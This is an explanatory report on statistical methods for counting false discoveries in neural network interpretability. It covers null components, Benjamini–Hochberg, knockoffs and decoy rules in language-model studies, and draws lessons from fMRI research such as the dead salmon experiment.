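# Null components as a measure of false discoveries in neural network interpretability

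## What is a false discovery in interpretability, and what is a null component?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A network computes its outputs through a long chain of arithmetic, using numbers called weights that are set during training. Even the engineers who trained it rarely know what those weights do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to find out. Researchers can split the network into parts and ask what each part does, or they can start from a concept, such as whether a text is positive or negative, and look for parts that correspond to it. Either way, a study may test thousands of parts and report the few that seem to do something. Some of those findings will be mistakes. A null component is a part that the researcher picks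 in advance because it should do nothing, and running the same tests on null components helps estimate how many findings are mistakes.

### Components, and the tools for studying them

Suppose we search a language model for sentiment as it reads a film review. The model splits the review into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A list of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in that space corresponds to a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, and a single neuron is the direction that puts all the weight on one of them.

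In 2017, researchers reported a "sentiment neuron" in an older kind of language model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) notes that later analysis suggested emotional content is spread over many neurons. A single neuron also often responds to several unrelated things. Much recent work therefore looks for directions rather than single neurons, on the hypothesis that models encode high-level concepts as directions.

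In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used most of the field's tools to look for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models. One tool was a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. They trained theirs on the activations at adjectives such as "incredible" and "horrible" in made-up reviews, and took a direction from the classifier's weights. Four other fitting methods gave much the same direction. Any two of the five directions had a cosine similarity of at least 73%, while a random direction had at most 2.4% with any of them.

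Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, to change what it writes. When Tigges and colleagues added larger and larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction, the model's continuations of a glowing review became steadily more hostile and stayed mostly coherent. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average. When they ablated the sentiment direction at every token and layer, on real reviews that Pythia had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the ablation removed 76% of the accuracy above chance.

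A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate model that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) writes the SAE's approximation of an activation $h$ as $b + Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $b$ is a constant offset and most entries of $z$ are zero. The features come without labels, so anyone who wants the sentiment features has to search the dictionary for them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used a dictionary of 32,768 features for a single layer of the smallest Pythia model.

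A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. Using their made-up reviews, Tigges and colleagues traced a circuit in GPT-2 made up of nine attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Some heads pick up the emotional words and write a summary of the sentiment at the later word "movie", and others read from those places to predict the next word. The researchers checked this by patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. They patched the circuit with activations from a review of the opposite sentiment. Patching only along the sentiment direction at the emotional words flipped the prediction 58.3% of the time, and patching along all directions flipped it 97% of the time.

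In this report, "component" means any part of a network that a study tests, whether a neuron, a direction, an SAE feature, an attention head or a whole circuit.

### Three claims, and what would make each one false

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that when a researcher reports finding a sentiment feature, this could mean that the feature predicts sentiment, that it is useful for steering sentiment, or that the model's own computation of sentiment depends on it. Each of these claims can be false for different reasons.

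The weakest claim is that the component's activity is associated with the concept. This is false if the association disappears on new text. A claim about sentiment is also false if the component responds to something that often occurs with sentiment, such as exclamation marks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives examples of the second kind of error. Its language-model-guided analysis examined 40 candidate "reasoning" features in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and classed none as genuine. It classed 36, with high confidence, as confounds, meaning that their association with reasoning was present in the data but they tracked things like formal sentence structure and specialist vocabulary.

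A stronger claim is that changing the component changes behaviour. This is false if the change does not recur, or if any disturbance of the same size would have changed behaviour as much. Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations will change what it writes. Tigges and colleagues checked for this by also ablating a small set of random directions, which moved their measures by less than 1%.

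The strongest claim is that the component carries out a step of the computation. This is false if the model reaches its answer by another route when there is no intervention, even if intervening on the component works perfectly. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model, following an earlier argument by Makelov and others. The model has three activations and computes its output by adding the second and third. On input A the activations are (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1. On input B they are (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0. The first activation distinguishes the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output but is zero for both inputs, so the difference in output comes from the third. Patching from A into B along the direction that mixes the first two activations equally changes B's activations to (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1, the same as A's. The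 direction distinguishes A from B and patching it reproduces A's output, but the unpatched model gets that output from the third activation, which the patch doesn't change.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general point with refusal, where a model declines to answer harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that effect for the conditions they tested, but not that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed as one of the field's basic failure modes. Some papers now try to avoid it by using different terms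 for different levels of evidence. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a particle physics network, calls a feature "candidate" if the only evidence for it is an association, "validated" if it holds up on fresh data and against matched controls, and "causal" if it also passes intervention tests.

A false discovery is a reported finding whose claim about a component is false. The same feature can be a true discovery under the first claim and a false one under the third, so counting false discoveries makes sense only once the claim is specified.

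### Why a 5% error rate is not a 5% false discovery rate

Most studies decide what to report with a threshold, often on a p-value. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. A fair coin gives 14 or more heads in 20 tosses about 6% of the time, so getting 14 heads gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The cut-off, called the significance level, is usually 5%. Pathway Commons' *Multiple Testing* stresses that researchers fix it before the experiment. At that level an irrelevant component has a 5% chance of passing, so about 500 out of 10,000 irrelevant components will pass, which is known as the problem of multiple comparisons.

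When a test has a 5% false positive rate, more than 5% of the findings it produces can be false. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 SAE features respond to sentiment, and that the test detects 80 of them.

| | Pass the test | Fail the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sentiment features | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Irrelevant features | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All features | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The study reports 575 features, and 495 of them, or 86%, are false discoveries. Readers of the study care about this percentage because it is the share of findings that are false, whereas the 5% is the share of irrelevant features that the study reports.

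The false share depends heavily on how rare the real features are. With 1,000 real features instead of 100, the same test would give 800 true findings and 450 false ones, and the false share would drop to 36%. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, makes the same base-rate argument about ordinary experiments and concludes that scientists who announce a discovery at p = 0.05 will be wrong at least 30% of the time. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, adds that findings are less likely to be true where researchers test more relationships with less preselection. Testing every feature in an SAE dictionary involves almost no preselection. The 100 in the table is invented, and nobody can do this calculation for a real study because nobody knows how many features in a real dictionary relate to sentiment.

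The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of a study's reported findings that are false, and is defined as zero if the study reports none. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected FDP, or its average over many repetitions of the study. In the example, the number of false passes would vary by about 20 between repetitions if the tests were independent, and by more if many features overlapped, so the FDP would vary too.

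Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the FDR as a replacement for the familywise error rate, the probability of making even one false finding across all the tests. Keeping that probability low across many tests makes real effects hard to detect. The usual method, Bonferroni's correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. In a simulation in *Comparing samples* (2014), a statistics primer, this cut the chance of detecting a real effect from 80% to about 0.2% at 10,000 tests, so a study with 1,000 real effects would find about two of them. Controlling the FDR allows some false findings but keeps many more of the true ones.

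Enkhbayar's study shows how easily the average rate of false discoveries can be confused with the proportion in one set of results. It tested 512 of the most active features for a link with sentiment and selected 129 at a target FDR of 10%. It then suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But even if all the method's assumptions hold, the 10% limit applies to the average over repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 could be false positives. The term "false discovery rate" has also been used for different quantities. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, Colquhoun (2015) concedes that it may have been the wrong name for the 30% figure, which concerns how to read a single experiment, whereas the multiple-comparisons literature uses the term for a whole batch of tests.

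### Measuring the error with nulls

Corrections for multiple comparisons require p-values, which interpretability studies may not have. Enkhbayar complains that researchers pick features that look interpretable or set arbitrary thresholds on activation strength. No formula gives the probability that a reader will see a theme in a feature's top ten snippets.

Even when a study reports p-values, they may rule out the wrong alternative. In a small demonstration, *Dead Salmons*, named after a brain-scanning experiment on a dead fish, fed 300 film-review sentences to a version of BERT, an older Google language model, with fully randomised weights. Some of the activation patterns correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment from the network's activations better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. The authors expect a standard correction to remove the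 correlations. They worry more about effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a randomised network.

The alternative is to measure the error directly, using null components. A null component is one that the researcher chooses before the analysis because the claimed effect should be absent from it, such as a random direction or a scrambled copy of a feature. The pipeline is the whole fixed procedure from choosing candidates to reporting a finding, including any search, scoring and threshold. The proposal is to send a set of nulls through the same pipeline as the real candidates and count how many pass. Geneticists already do something similar. For example, *Functional 5′ UTR motif discovery with LESMoN* scrambled its genetic sequences and put them through the same procedure as the real ones.

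*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses the term "null acceptance rate" for the share of nulls that pass. This rate is different from the FDR: if nulls behaved like the irrelevant features in the table, their acceptance rate would be 5% in a study where 86% of the findings were false. Estimating the FDR from the null acceptance rate takes further arithmetic and some assumptions.

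Identical treatment includes any fitting. Tigges and colleagues compared a direction that they had fitted to change the model's output with unfitted random directions. This rules out the possibility that ablating any direction would have the same effect, but it doesn't show how large an effect fitting can produce from noise. A null for that question would also have to be fitted, for instance to shuffled sentiment labels. The gap matters less in their case than it might, since they fitted their directions on made-up reviews and then tested them on real ones.

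Choosing nulls is also hard, because the judgement that something should be absent can be mistaken. Commas have no sentiment of their own, but Tigges and colleagues found that ablating the sentiment direction at the commas alone lowered accuracy by 18%, because the model had stored a summary of each phrase there. Activations at commas would therefore be a poor null for a sentiment study.

A pipeline that rejected everything would have a perfect null acceptance rate, so a study also needs positive controls, which are components known to have the effect, to check that the test can detect it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* built positive controls for an ablation test of SAE features, using directions calculated to influence the model's prediction of a given word. The test detected 90% of them in the 160-million-parameter Pythia. In the 410-million-parameter version, ablating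 the control directions often had the wrong relative effect, so they could not be used to validate the test, and a feature that failed the test in that model might still have had the effect.

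## How do null components give an estimate of the false discovery rate?

Suppose a study tests 1,000 SAE features for a response to sentiment, and 150 pass. The researchers also run 200 null features through the same pipeline, and 6 pass, a null acceptance rate of 3%. If irrelevant real features pass as often as the nulls do, about 3% of the irrelevant features among the 1,000 have also passed. At most 1,000 features are irrelevant, so we should expect at most about 30 false passes. The estimated false share is therefore 30 out of 150, or 20%.

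The general formula is

$$\widehat{\text{FDP}} = \frac{p_0 \, m \, (D/K)}{R}$$

where $m$ is the number of real candidates, $K$ is the number of nulls, $R$ and $D$ are the numbers of candidates and nulls that pass, and $p_0$ is the share of candidates that are truly irrelevant. The top of the fraction estimates the number of false passes, and the bottom is the number of findings.

Setting $p_0$ to 1, as in the example, is cautious because it can only make the estimate larger. The increase is small when real effects are rare. In the previous section's example of 10,000 features, where 5% of the irrelevant ones passed, the estimate would be 500/575, or 87%, while the true share of false discoveries was 86%. With 1,000 real features instead of 100, the estimate would be 500/1,250, or 40%, while the true share would be 36%.

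### What if the nulls are unlike the irrelevant components?

The formula uses the nulls' pass rate in place of the irrelevant candidates' pass rate, which nobody can measure directly. If the researchers fixed the cut-off in advance, this substitution works if the two rates are equal on average. The formal guarantees described below need a stronger condition called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the labels "null" and "candidate" among the nulls and the irrelevant candidates would not change the joint distribution of their scores.

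If irrelevant features pass at a different rate from the nulls, the estimate is wrong by roughly the ratio between the two rates. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 features are irrelevant. If they pass 3% of the time, like the nulls, then 27 of the 150 findings are false, or 18%, which is slightly below the estimate of 20%. If they pass 6% of the time, 54 findings are false, or 36%, but the estimate is still 20%. If they pass only 1% of the time, 9 findings are false, or 6%, and the estimate is more than three times too high.

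Nulls that pass too rarely are the more dangerous problem, because they make the estimated false discovery rate too low. For example, a study of sentiment steering might score vectors by how much they change the model's output. If the null vectors are shorter than the real ones, they will change the output less and pass less often, even if none of the real vectors has anything to do with sentiment. Nulls that pass too often, as activations at commas would in a sentiment study, lead researchers to discard good findings.

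### How many nulls does a study need?

Even if the nulls are perfectly exchangeable, six passes are too few for a precise estimate. With 6 passes out of 200 nulls, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is about 1.1% to 6.4%. Putting the ends of that interval into the formula gives false shares of about 7% and 43%, a difference that could change whether a reader relies on the list of features.

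The problem remains even if no nulls pass. With $D = 0$ the formula gives an estimate of zero, but all 200 nulls would still fail about 5% of the time if the true pass rate were 1.5%. At that rate we'd expect up to 15 false passes among the 1,000 candidates, which is 10% of the 150 findings. So zero passes among 200 nulls only bounds the false share at about 10%.

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many nulls pass, with a relative error roughly proportional to one over the square root of that number. With 1,000 nulls and the same 3% pass rate, 30 nulls would pass and the range would narrow to about 14% to 28%. With 10,000 nulls, it would be about 18% to 22%. A stricter test needs more nulls because fewer of them pass. If only 0.3% passed, a study would need 2,000 nulls to expect the same six passes.

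These ranges assume that the nulls pass or fail independently. If researchers tested ten thousand shuffled copies of the same five features, they would learn a lot about those five features and much less about the rest of the dictionary. The ranges also leave out chance variation in the number of false passes in a particular study. If we expect 30 false passes, the actual number will typically differ from 30 by about five.

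### Turning nulls into p-values

So far the estimate comes with no guarantee, and it gets worse if researchers pick the cut-off after seeing how many nulls pass. They will tend to pick one that few nulls happened to reach. One way to get a guarantee is to convert the nulls into p-values. For each candidate, the researcher computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of nulls scoring at least as high}}{K + 1}$$

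An irrelevant candidate that is exchangeable with $K$ nulls is equally likely to take any rank among the $K + 1$ components. It comes first with probability $1/(K+1)$ and in the top two with probability $2/(K+1)$, so its rank divided by $K + 1$ is a valid p-value.

The "+1" in the numerator counts the candidate itself. Without it, a feature that outscored all 200 nulls would have a p-value of zero, although an irrelevant feature does this once in 201 tries. A p-value of zero also remains significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. Phipson and Smyth found in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) that many published algorithms and software tools make this mistake when they build nulls by shuffling data. In most cases the published p-values are too small by about one divided by the number of shuffles.

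The next step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard method for keeping the FDR below a chosen limit $\alpha$:

1. Rank the candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Compare the p-value at each rank $k$ with $\alpha k/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ at which the p-value is no bigger than $\alpha k/m$.
4. Report the top $k$ candidates, and report nothing if no rank meets the condition.

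In the running example, six nulls score at least as high as the weakest of the 150 features, so its p-value is 7/201, or about 0.035. With a 10% limit, the largest allowed p-value at rank 150 is 0.1 × 150/1,000, or 0.015, so the study can't report all 150.

This turns out to be the same calculation as before. If $D$ nulls score at least as high as the candidate at rank $k$, the comparison in step 2 rearranges to

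$$\frac{D + 1}{K + 1} \cdot \frac{m}{k} \le \alpha$$

The left side is the original estimator with $p_0 = 1$ and 1 added to both $D$ and $K$. At the original cut-off it gives about 23% instead of 20%. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, use this form of the procedure, starting from the loosest cut-off and tightening it until the estimate falls to the limit. The table shows how the procedure could run in our example, using invented counts below the first row.

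| Features passing | Nulls passing | Estimate without "+1" | Estimate with "+1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6 | 20% | 23% |
| 120 | 2 | 8% | 12% |
| 110 | 1 | 5% | 9% |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 8% |
| 40 | 0 | 0% | 12% |

With a 10% limit, the study reports 110 features. Without the correction, it would have reported 120. The last row shows the drawback of having few nulls. If only 40 features had outscored every null, and no looser cut-off had met the limit, the study could not have reported any features, even those 40.

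Mary and Roquain prove that this procedure keeps the FDR at or below $p_0\alpha$, provided that the nulls and the irrelevant candidates are exchangeable and their scores are independent of the real effects' scores. They also show that it takes roughly $m/(\alpha k)$ nulls to find real effects about as well as someone who knew the exact distribution of null scores, where $k$ is now the number of real effects strong enough to detect. For 1,000 candidates and a 10% limit, the formula gives about 100 nulls if 100 features are detectable, but 10,000 if only one is. Researchers looking for a handful of features in a large dictionary are closer to the second case.

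Using one set of nulls for every candidate makes the p-values depend on each other. If the 200 nulls happen to score low, all 1,000 p-values come out too small. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied this for outlier detection, where the nulls are data points known to be normal. They prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds if the irrelevant candidates are independent of each other and of the nulls, and their scores come from the same continuous distribution as the nulls' scores. It holds because the dependence is positive. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines this to mean that learning that an irrelevant candidate's p-value is larger never makes it less likely that the p-values as a group are large.

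Other statistical methods can fail under the same dependence. Bates and colleagues show this for Fisher's combination test, which pools many p-values to test whether there is any effect at all. In a large study with three candidates for every null, Fisher's test at a nominal 5% error rate gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

The components of a neural network may not meet these conditions. Two features that often fire on the same tokens will tend to pass or fail together, and an irrelevant feature may overlap with a real one. Independently drawn nulls won't reproduce these dependencies. The theorems therefore support the method most strongly when researchers have some reason to think the scores are close to independent.

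The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of nulls, so the set used in a single study may let through more irrelevant candidates than intended. Bates and colleagues calculate that with 100 nulls, a cut-off meant to pass 10% of irrelevant candidates has a non-negligible chance of passing more than 15%. With 1,600 nulls, it is very unlikely to pass more than 12%. But a cut-off meant to pass 1% could still quite possibly pass more than 1.5%, because only about 16 of the nulls lie beyond it.

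They also construct stricter p-values that are valid for at least 90% of null sets, or another share the researcher chooses. With 1,000 nulls, an ordinary p-value of about 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046. These increases make it substantially harder to detect a few strong effects among thousands of candidates.

A study that has p-values can also use Storey's method to estimate $p_0$ instead of cautiously setting it to 1. Irrelevant candidates have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half are above 0.5, whereas real effects mostly have small p-values. If 430 of the 1,000 features had p-values above 0.5, we'd infer that about 860 were irrelevant. The corrected estimate at the original cut-off would then fall from 23% to 20%. Bates and colleagues prove that a version of this adjustment keeps the FDR guarantee under the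 same conditions as before.

### Knockoffs

The knockoff method gives each candidate its own null, a synthetic counterpart, instead of comparing all candidates with one shared set of nulls. The researcher then checks whether the candidate or its counterpart scores higher. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced the method for linear regression, where the aim is to find which of many features help to predict an outcome.

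A knockoff has to resemble its original closely without having any link of its own to the outcome. If $X$ is the table of features, scaled so that each column has length 1, and $\Sigma = X^\top X$ records how the features overlap, the table of knockoffs $\tilde X$ must satisfy

$$\tilde X^\top \tilde X = \Sigma, \qquad X^\top \tilde X = \Sigma - \text{diag}(s)$$

The first equation requires the knockoffs to overlap with each other exactly as the originals do. The second requires each knockoff to overlap with every other original feature exactly as its original does. The numbers in $s$ determine how much each knockoff differs from its original. Barber and Candès make them as large as possible, because a real feature can hardly score higher than a near-copy of itself.

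The researcher then fits one model to the originals and knockoffs together. Barber and Candès use the lasso, a regression with an adjustable penalty. Features stay out of the model when the penalty is high and enter as it falls. A feature's score is the penalty at which it enters, so strong predictors score high. Each pair gets a statistic $W$, whose size is the higher of the two scores. $W$ is positive if the original scored higher and negative if the knockoff did. Many other scores would work, and the main requirement is that swapping a feature with its knockoff flips the sign of $W$.

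Swapping an irrelevant feature with its knockoff doesn't change the distribution of the data. Its $W$ is therefore equally likely to be positive or negative, independent of its size and of the other signs. So for any threshold $t$, the number of irrelevant features with $W \ge t$ has the same distribution as the number with $W \le -t$. Relevant features seldom have large negative values, so most features with $W \le -t$ are irrelevant. The number of features with $W \le -t$ therefore estimates how many features with $W \ge t$ are irrelevant, even though we don't know which ones they are.

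The version with an exact guarantee, called knockoff+, reports every feature with $W \ge T$, where $T$ is the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W \ge t} \le q$$

and $q$ is the FDR limit. If 150 of our 1,000 features had large positive values and 14 had equally large negative values, the ratio would be 15/150, and the study could report all 150 at a 10% limit. The smallest list that can ever meet a 10% limit has ten features, since the top of the fraction is at least 1.

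The proof shows why the 1 is needed. At the chosen threshold, the FDP is at most $q$ times $V^+/(1 + V^-)$, where $V^+$ and $V^-$ are the numbers of irrelevant features on the positive and negative sides. The signs of these features are like coin flips, so the ratio behaves like the number of heads divided by one plus the number of tails. Its average is always slightly below 1, so the FDR is at most $q$. Without the added 1, the average would be infinite, because sometimes there are no tails. Barber and Candès also prove that searching for the best threshold does not push the average above 1.

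Rajchert and Keich (2022), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Competition*, asked whether a number smaller than 1 would be enough, since that would let studies report more findings. They prove that, for common limits such as 1%, 5% and 10%, any smaller number either leaves the list of findings unchanged or lets the FDR exceed the limit in some cases. In their simulations of a deliberately difficult case, the FDR exceeded the limit with about 300 candidates.

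### Why shuffling may not be enough

Shuffling the real features seems easier than building knockoffs, but it can leave the false share well above the chosen limit. Barber and Candès tested shuffled features as twins on simulated data with 300 observations and 100 features. All the features were moderately correlated with each other, and the outcome depended on 30 of them. Shuffling the rows of the table kept the correlations among the shuffled features but broke their link to the outcome. With a 20% limit, the false share averaged 12.29% over 1,000 trials with knockoffs and 45.61% with shuffled features.

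The shuffled features failed because shuffling also broke their correlation with the original features. An irrelevant original was still correlated with the 30 real ones, so it often looked useful and entered the model early. Its shuffled copy lacked that correlation and almost never entered first. This is the case where nulls pass too rarely, and it is an easy mistake to make with neural networks because their components are often strongly correlated.

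The original method applies only to linear models with at least as many observations as features. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) removed both restrictions in *Panning for Gold* with "model-X" knockoffs, which work for any relationship between the features and the outcome. The researcher has to know the joint distribution of the features, but the paper gives preliminary evidence that an estimate can be good enough. On genetic data from a study of Crohn's disease, the new method made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. Enkhbayar used model-X knockoffs to select 129 sentiment features, with a Gaussian approximation to the features' distribution.

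Knockoffs also test a narrower claim than whether a component is associated with a concept. In the model-X method, a feature is irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once we know all the other features. Suppose one SAE feature fires on emotional words and another fires on film reviews that contain those words. The second may predict sentiment well on its own, but if it adds nothing to the first, reporting it would be a false discovery. A study that tests only for association with sentiment would count it as a true discovery.

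### Matching nulls without running out of them

A large shared set of nulls may suit some candidates badly, while matching nulls to each candidate leaves only a few for each comparison. *Compound p-values for competition-based testing* (Lee, Barber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cancer research. A model predicts gene activity across a slice of stomach tissue, and a few small regions with measured activity supply the nulls. The slice contains 15 kinds of tissue, in different proportions inside and outside the measured regions, so pooling all the nulls would make the p-values badly wrong. Comparing each location only with similar tissue is fairer but leaves fewer nulls for each test. A candidate with just five nulls can't have a p-value below 1/6, so if every candidate had five, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could never report anything at a 10% limit.

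Competition avoids this problem. Each candidate first has to outscore its own nulls. The researcher then compares the winning candidates with the nulls that won in their own groups, which pools the evidence from many small groups. Knockoffs and target-decoy competition, a method from proteomics, both work this way. When all the groups are the same size, Lee and colleagues show that these methods amount to running Benjamini–Hochberg on "compound" p-values, which are valid in total over all the irrelevant candidates but not necessarily for each one. In the knockoff example above, the weakest of the 150 features has a compound p-value of 15/1,000, or 0.015, which is exactly the Benjamini–Hochberg limit at that rank. Because the guarantee covers only the total, this value would be misleading as evidence about that one feature.

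Lee and colleagues extend the method to groups of different sizes. A null that wins in a group with many nulls counts for less, because nulls had more chances to win there. The extension weakens the guarantee. With two group sizes, for example, their bound on the FDR can be up to twice the chosen limit, although the FDR often stayed within the limit in their experiments. Interpretability researchers could therefore match nulls to features on properties such as firing rate without needing thousands of nulls for each feature.

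### A decoy rule without the "+1"

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tested the simple estimator in a setting close to interpretability. Its procedure, JANUS, looks for patterns in a language model's mistakes rather than its internals, such as a higher error rate on long questions. Each candidate is a yes/no property of the test questions, and its score is the difference in error rate between questions that have the property and questions that don't. The decoys are copies of the properties with the yes/no labels shuffled across questions.

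JANUS chooses the loosest cut-off at which the estimated FDP is at most 10%, using the formula with $p_0 = 1$ and without the "+1". It then checks the selected patterns on held-out questions. A pattern counts as confirmed if the difference on those questions has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

Repantis and colleagues tested how often the rule finds patterns that aren't there by shuffling the errors across questions, which removes any real link between errors and properties. They did this 50,000 times for each of three audits of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Every finding in these runs is false, so the FDP is 100% when the rule selects anything and zero otherwise. The FDR therefore equals the chance that the rule selects anything, which would be below 10% if the method worked as intended.

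On the audit based on LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, JANUS selected at least one pattern in 23.0% of runs. Benjamini–Hochberg, applied to exact p-values with the same 10% limit, did so in 4.6%. The check on fresh questions reduced these rates to 8.5% and 1.4%. On the other two audits, JANUS's decoy rule selected at least one pattern in 11.0% and 9.9% of runs, compared with 5.4% and 6.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

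The missing "+1" explains much of the gap. The LongBench audit had 41 candidate properties and 100 decoys. If a single property outscores every decoy, then $D = 0$, the estimated FDP is zero and the rule selects that property. This often happens by chance. If the scores were exchangeable and had no ties, a real property would have the highest of the 141 scores 29% of the time. The simulated rate was a little lower, probably because scores from small samples are often tied and many of the properties overlap. Adding one to $D$ and $K$ would raise the estimate for that lone property to 41 × 1/101, or 41%, and the rule would not select it. At least five properties would have to outscore every decoy before the rule selected any of them.

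More decoys also help, because a lone property must then outscore more of them to be selected. In a second set of simulations for the same audit, the rate of false selections was 22.6% with 100 decoys, 14.1% with 200 and 9.8% with 1,000. With the "+1", a shortage of decoys would lead to missed findings instead of false ones. At a 10% limit, a single real pattern among 41 candidates could pass only if there were at least 409 decoys, however strong the pattern was. Even then, JANUS would lack a formal guarantee, because it shuffles each property separately. This destroys the overlaps between properties, so the decoys are not fully exchangeable with the real candidates.

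Repantis and colleagues also measured how often JANUS finds a real pattern. They simulated audits in which one property raised the error rate and the others had no effect. When the increase was 5 percentage points, JANUS confirmed the pattern in at most 1% of runs. At 15 points, it did so in 3.8% to 9.7% of runs, depending on the audit. Confirming the pattern in about 80% of runs required an increase of 36 or 37 points in two of the audits and 46 or 47 points in the LongBench audit.

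JANUS confirmed no patterns in the actual questions from LongBench or from MuSiQue, another public benchmark. Given those detection rates, the model's errors could still follow patterns of 5 to 15 points. Adding decoys would do little to reveal them, because each audit searched only 55 to 80 questions, and differences of that size are hard to distinguish from noise in so small a sample.

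## What has neuroscience learned from running analyses on null data?

Neuroscientists faced the problem of false discoveries before interpretability researchers did, and in similar data. A functional MRI (fMRI) scan tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in about 130,000 small cubes called voxels. Electrodes can record hundreds of neurons at once. Researchers test each voxel or neuron and report those that seem to respond. Some have also run the same analyses on data that could not contain the effect, and standard methods often gave positive results anyway.

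### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) ran an ordinary brain-scanning experiment on a dead salmon. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. The photographs came in 10-second blocks, with 12 seconds of rest between them. They then tested each voxel for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods.

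At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of the 8,064 voxels passed, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Chance easily explains this. We'd expect about eight voxels to pass by chance at that threshold, and the number can vary a lot because researchers smooth the images, which makes neighbouring voxels pass or fail together. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons by controlling either the FDR or the familywise error rate, no voxels passed, even with the limit relaxed to 25%.

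Many researchers at the time skipped this correction. Bennett and colleagues checked fMRI papers from 2008 in five journals and found the correction in 60% to 75% of them, depending on the journal. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had used it. Researchers who skipped it tended to rely on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size, much like the analysis that found activity in the salmon.

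The dead salmon experiment showed that fMRI analyses can produce false positives when they are not corrected for multiple comparisons. It did not estimate the false discovery rate of fMRI studies, which also depends on how many real effects there are to find in living subjects. Similarly, the "dead salmon" tests that interpretability researchers now run on randomised language models do not by themselves estimate the false discovery rate of interpretability studies.

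Correction has since become normal practice. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier review in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction. In its own sample of 388 papers from 2017, 95.6% reported corrected results.

### Resting people and imaginary tasks

Correcting for multiple comparisons works only if the software models noise correctly. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested this with scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner. They analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task, for example in ten-second bursts separated by ten seconds of rest. They drew 20 or 40 people at random, and either looked for activity that the whole group shared or compared one half with the other. Every finding was false, because nobody had done a task and the halves differed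 only by chance.

They ran three million of these analyses, using a permutation test and the three most common software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They set the familywise error rate to 5%, so about one analysis in 20 should have produced at least one false positive. When the packages tested each voxel separately, the share that did was usually below 5%.

Most fMRI studies test clusters instead, because this makes weak effects easier to detect. The software selects the voxels that pass an initial threshold, then reports any group of adjoining voxels that is larger than expected from noise. With an initial threshold of p = 0.001, typically 5–15% of the analyses produced at least one false cluster. With a looser threshold of p = 0.01, typically 20–40% did, and the worst combination of settings reached 70%.

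The typical ranges come from *fMRI clustering and false-positive rates*, a reply by AFNI's maintainers, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017). They called Eklund and colleagues' conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" because the paper had highlighted the 70% figure. Eklund and colleagues answered that they had wanted to show how severe the problem could be, but agreed that the figure had given too pessimistic a view.

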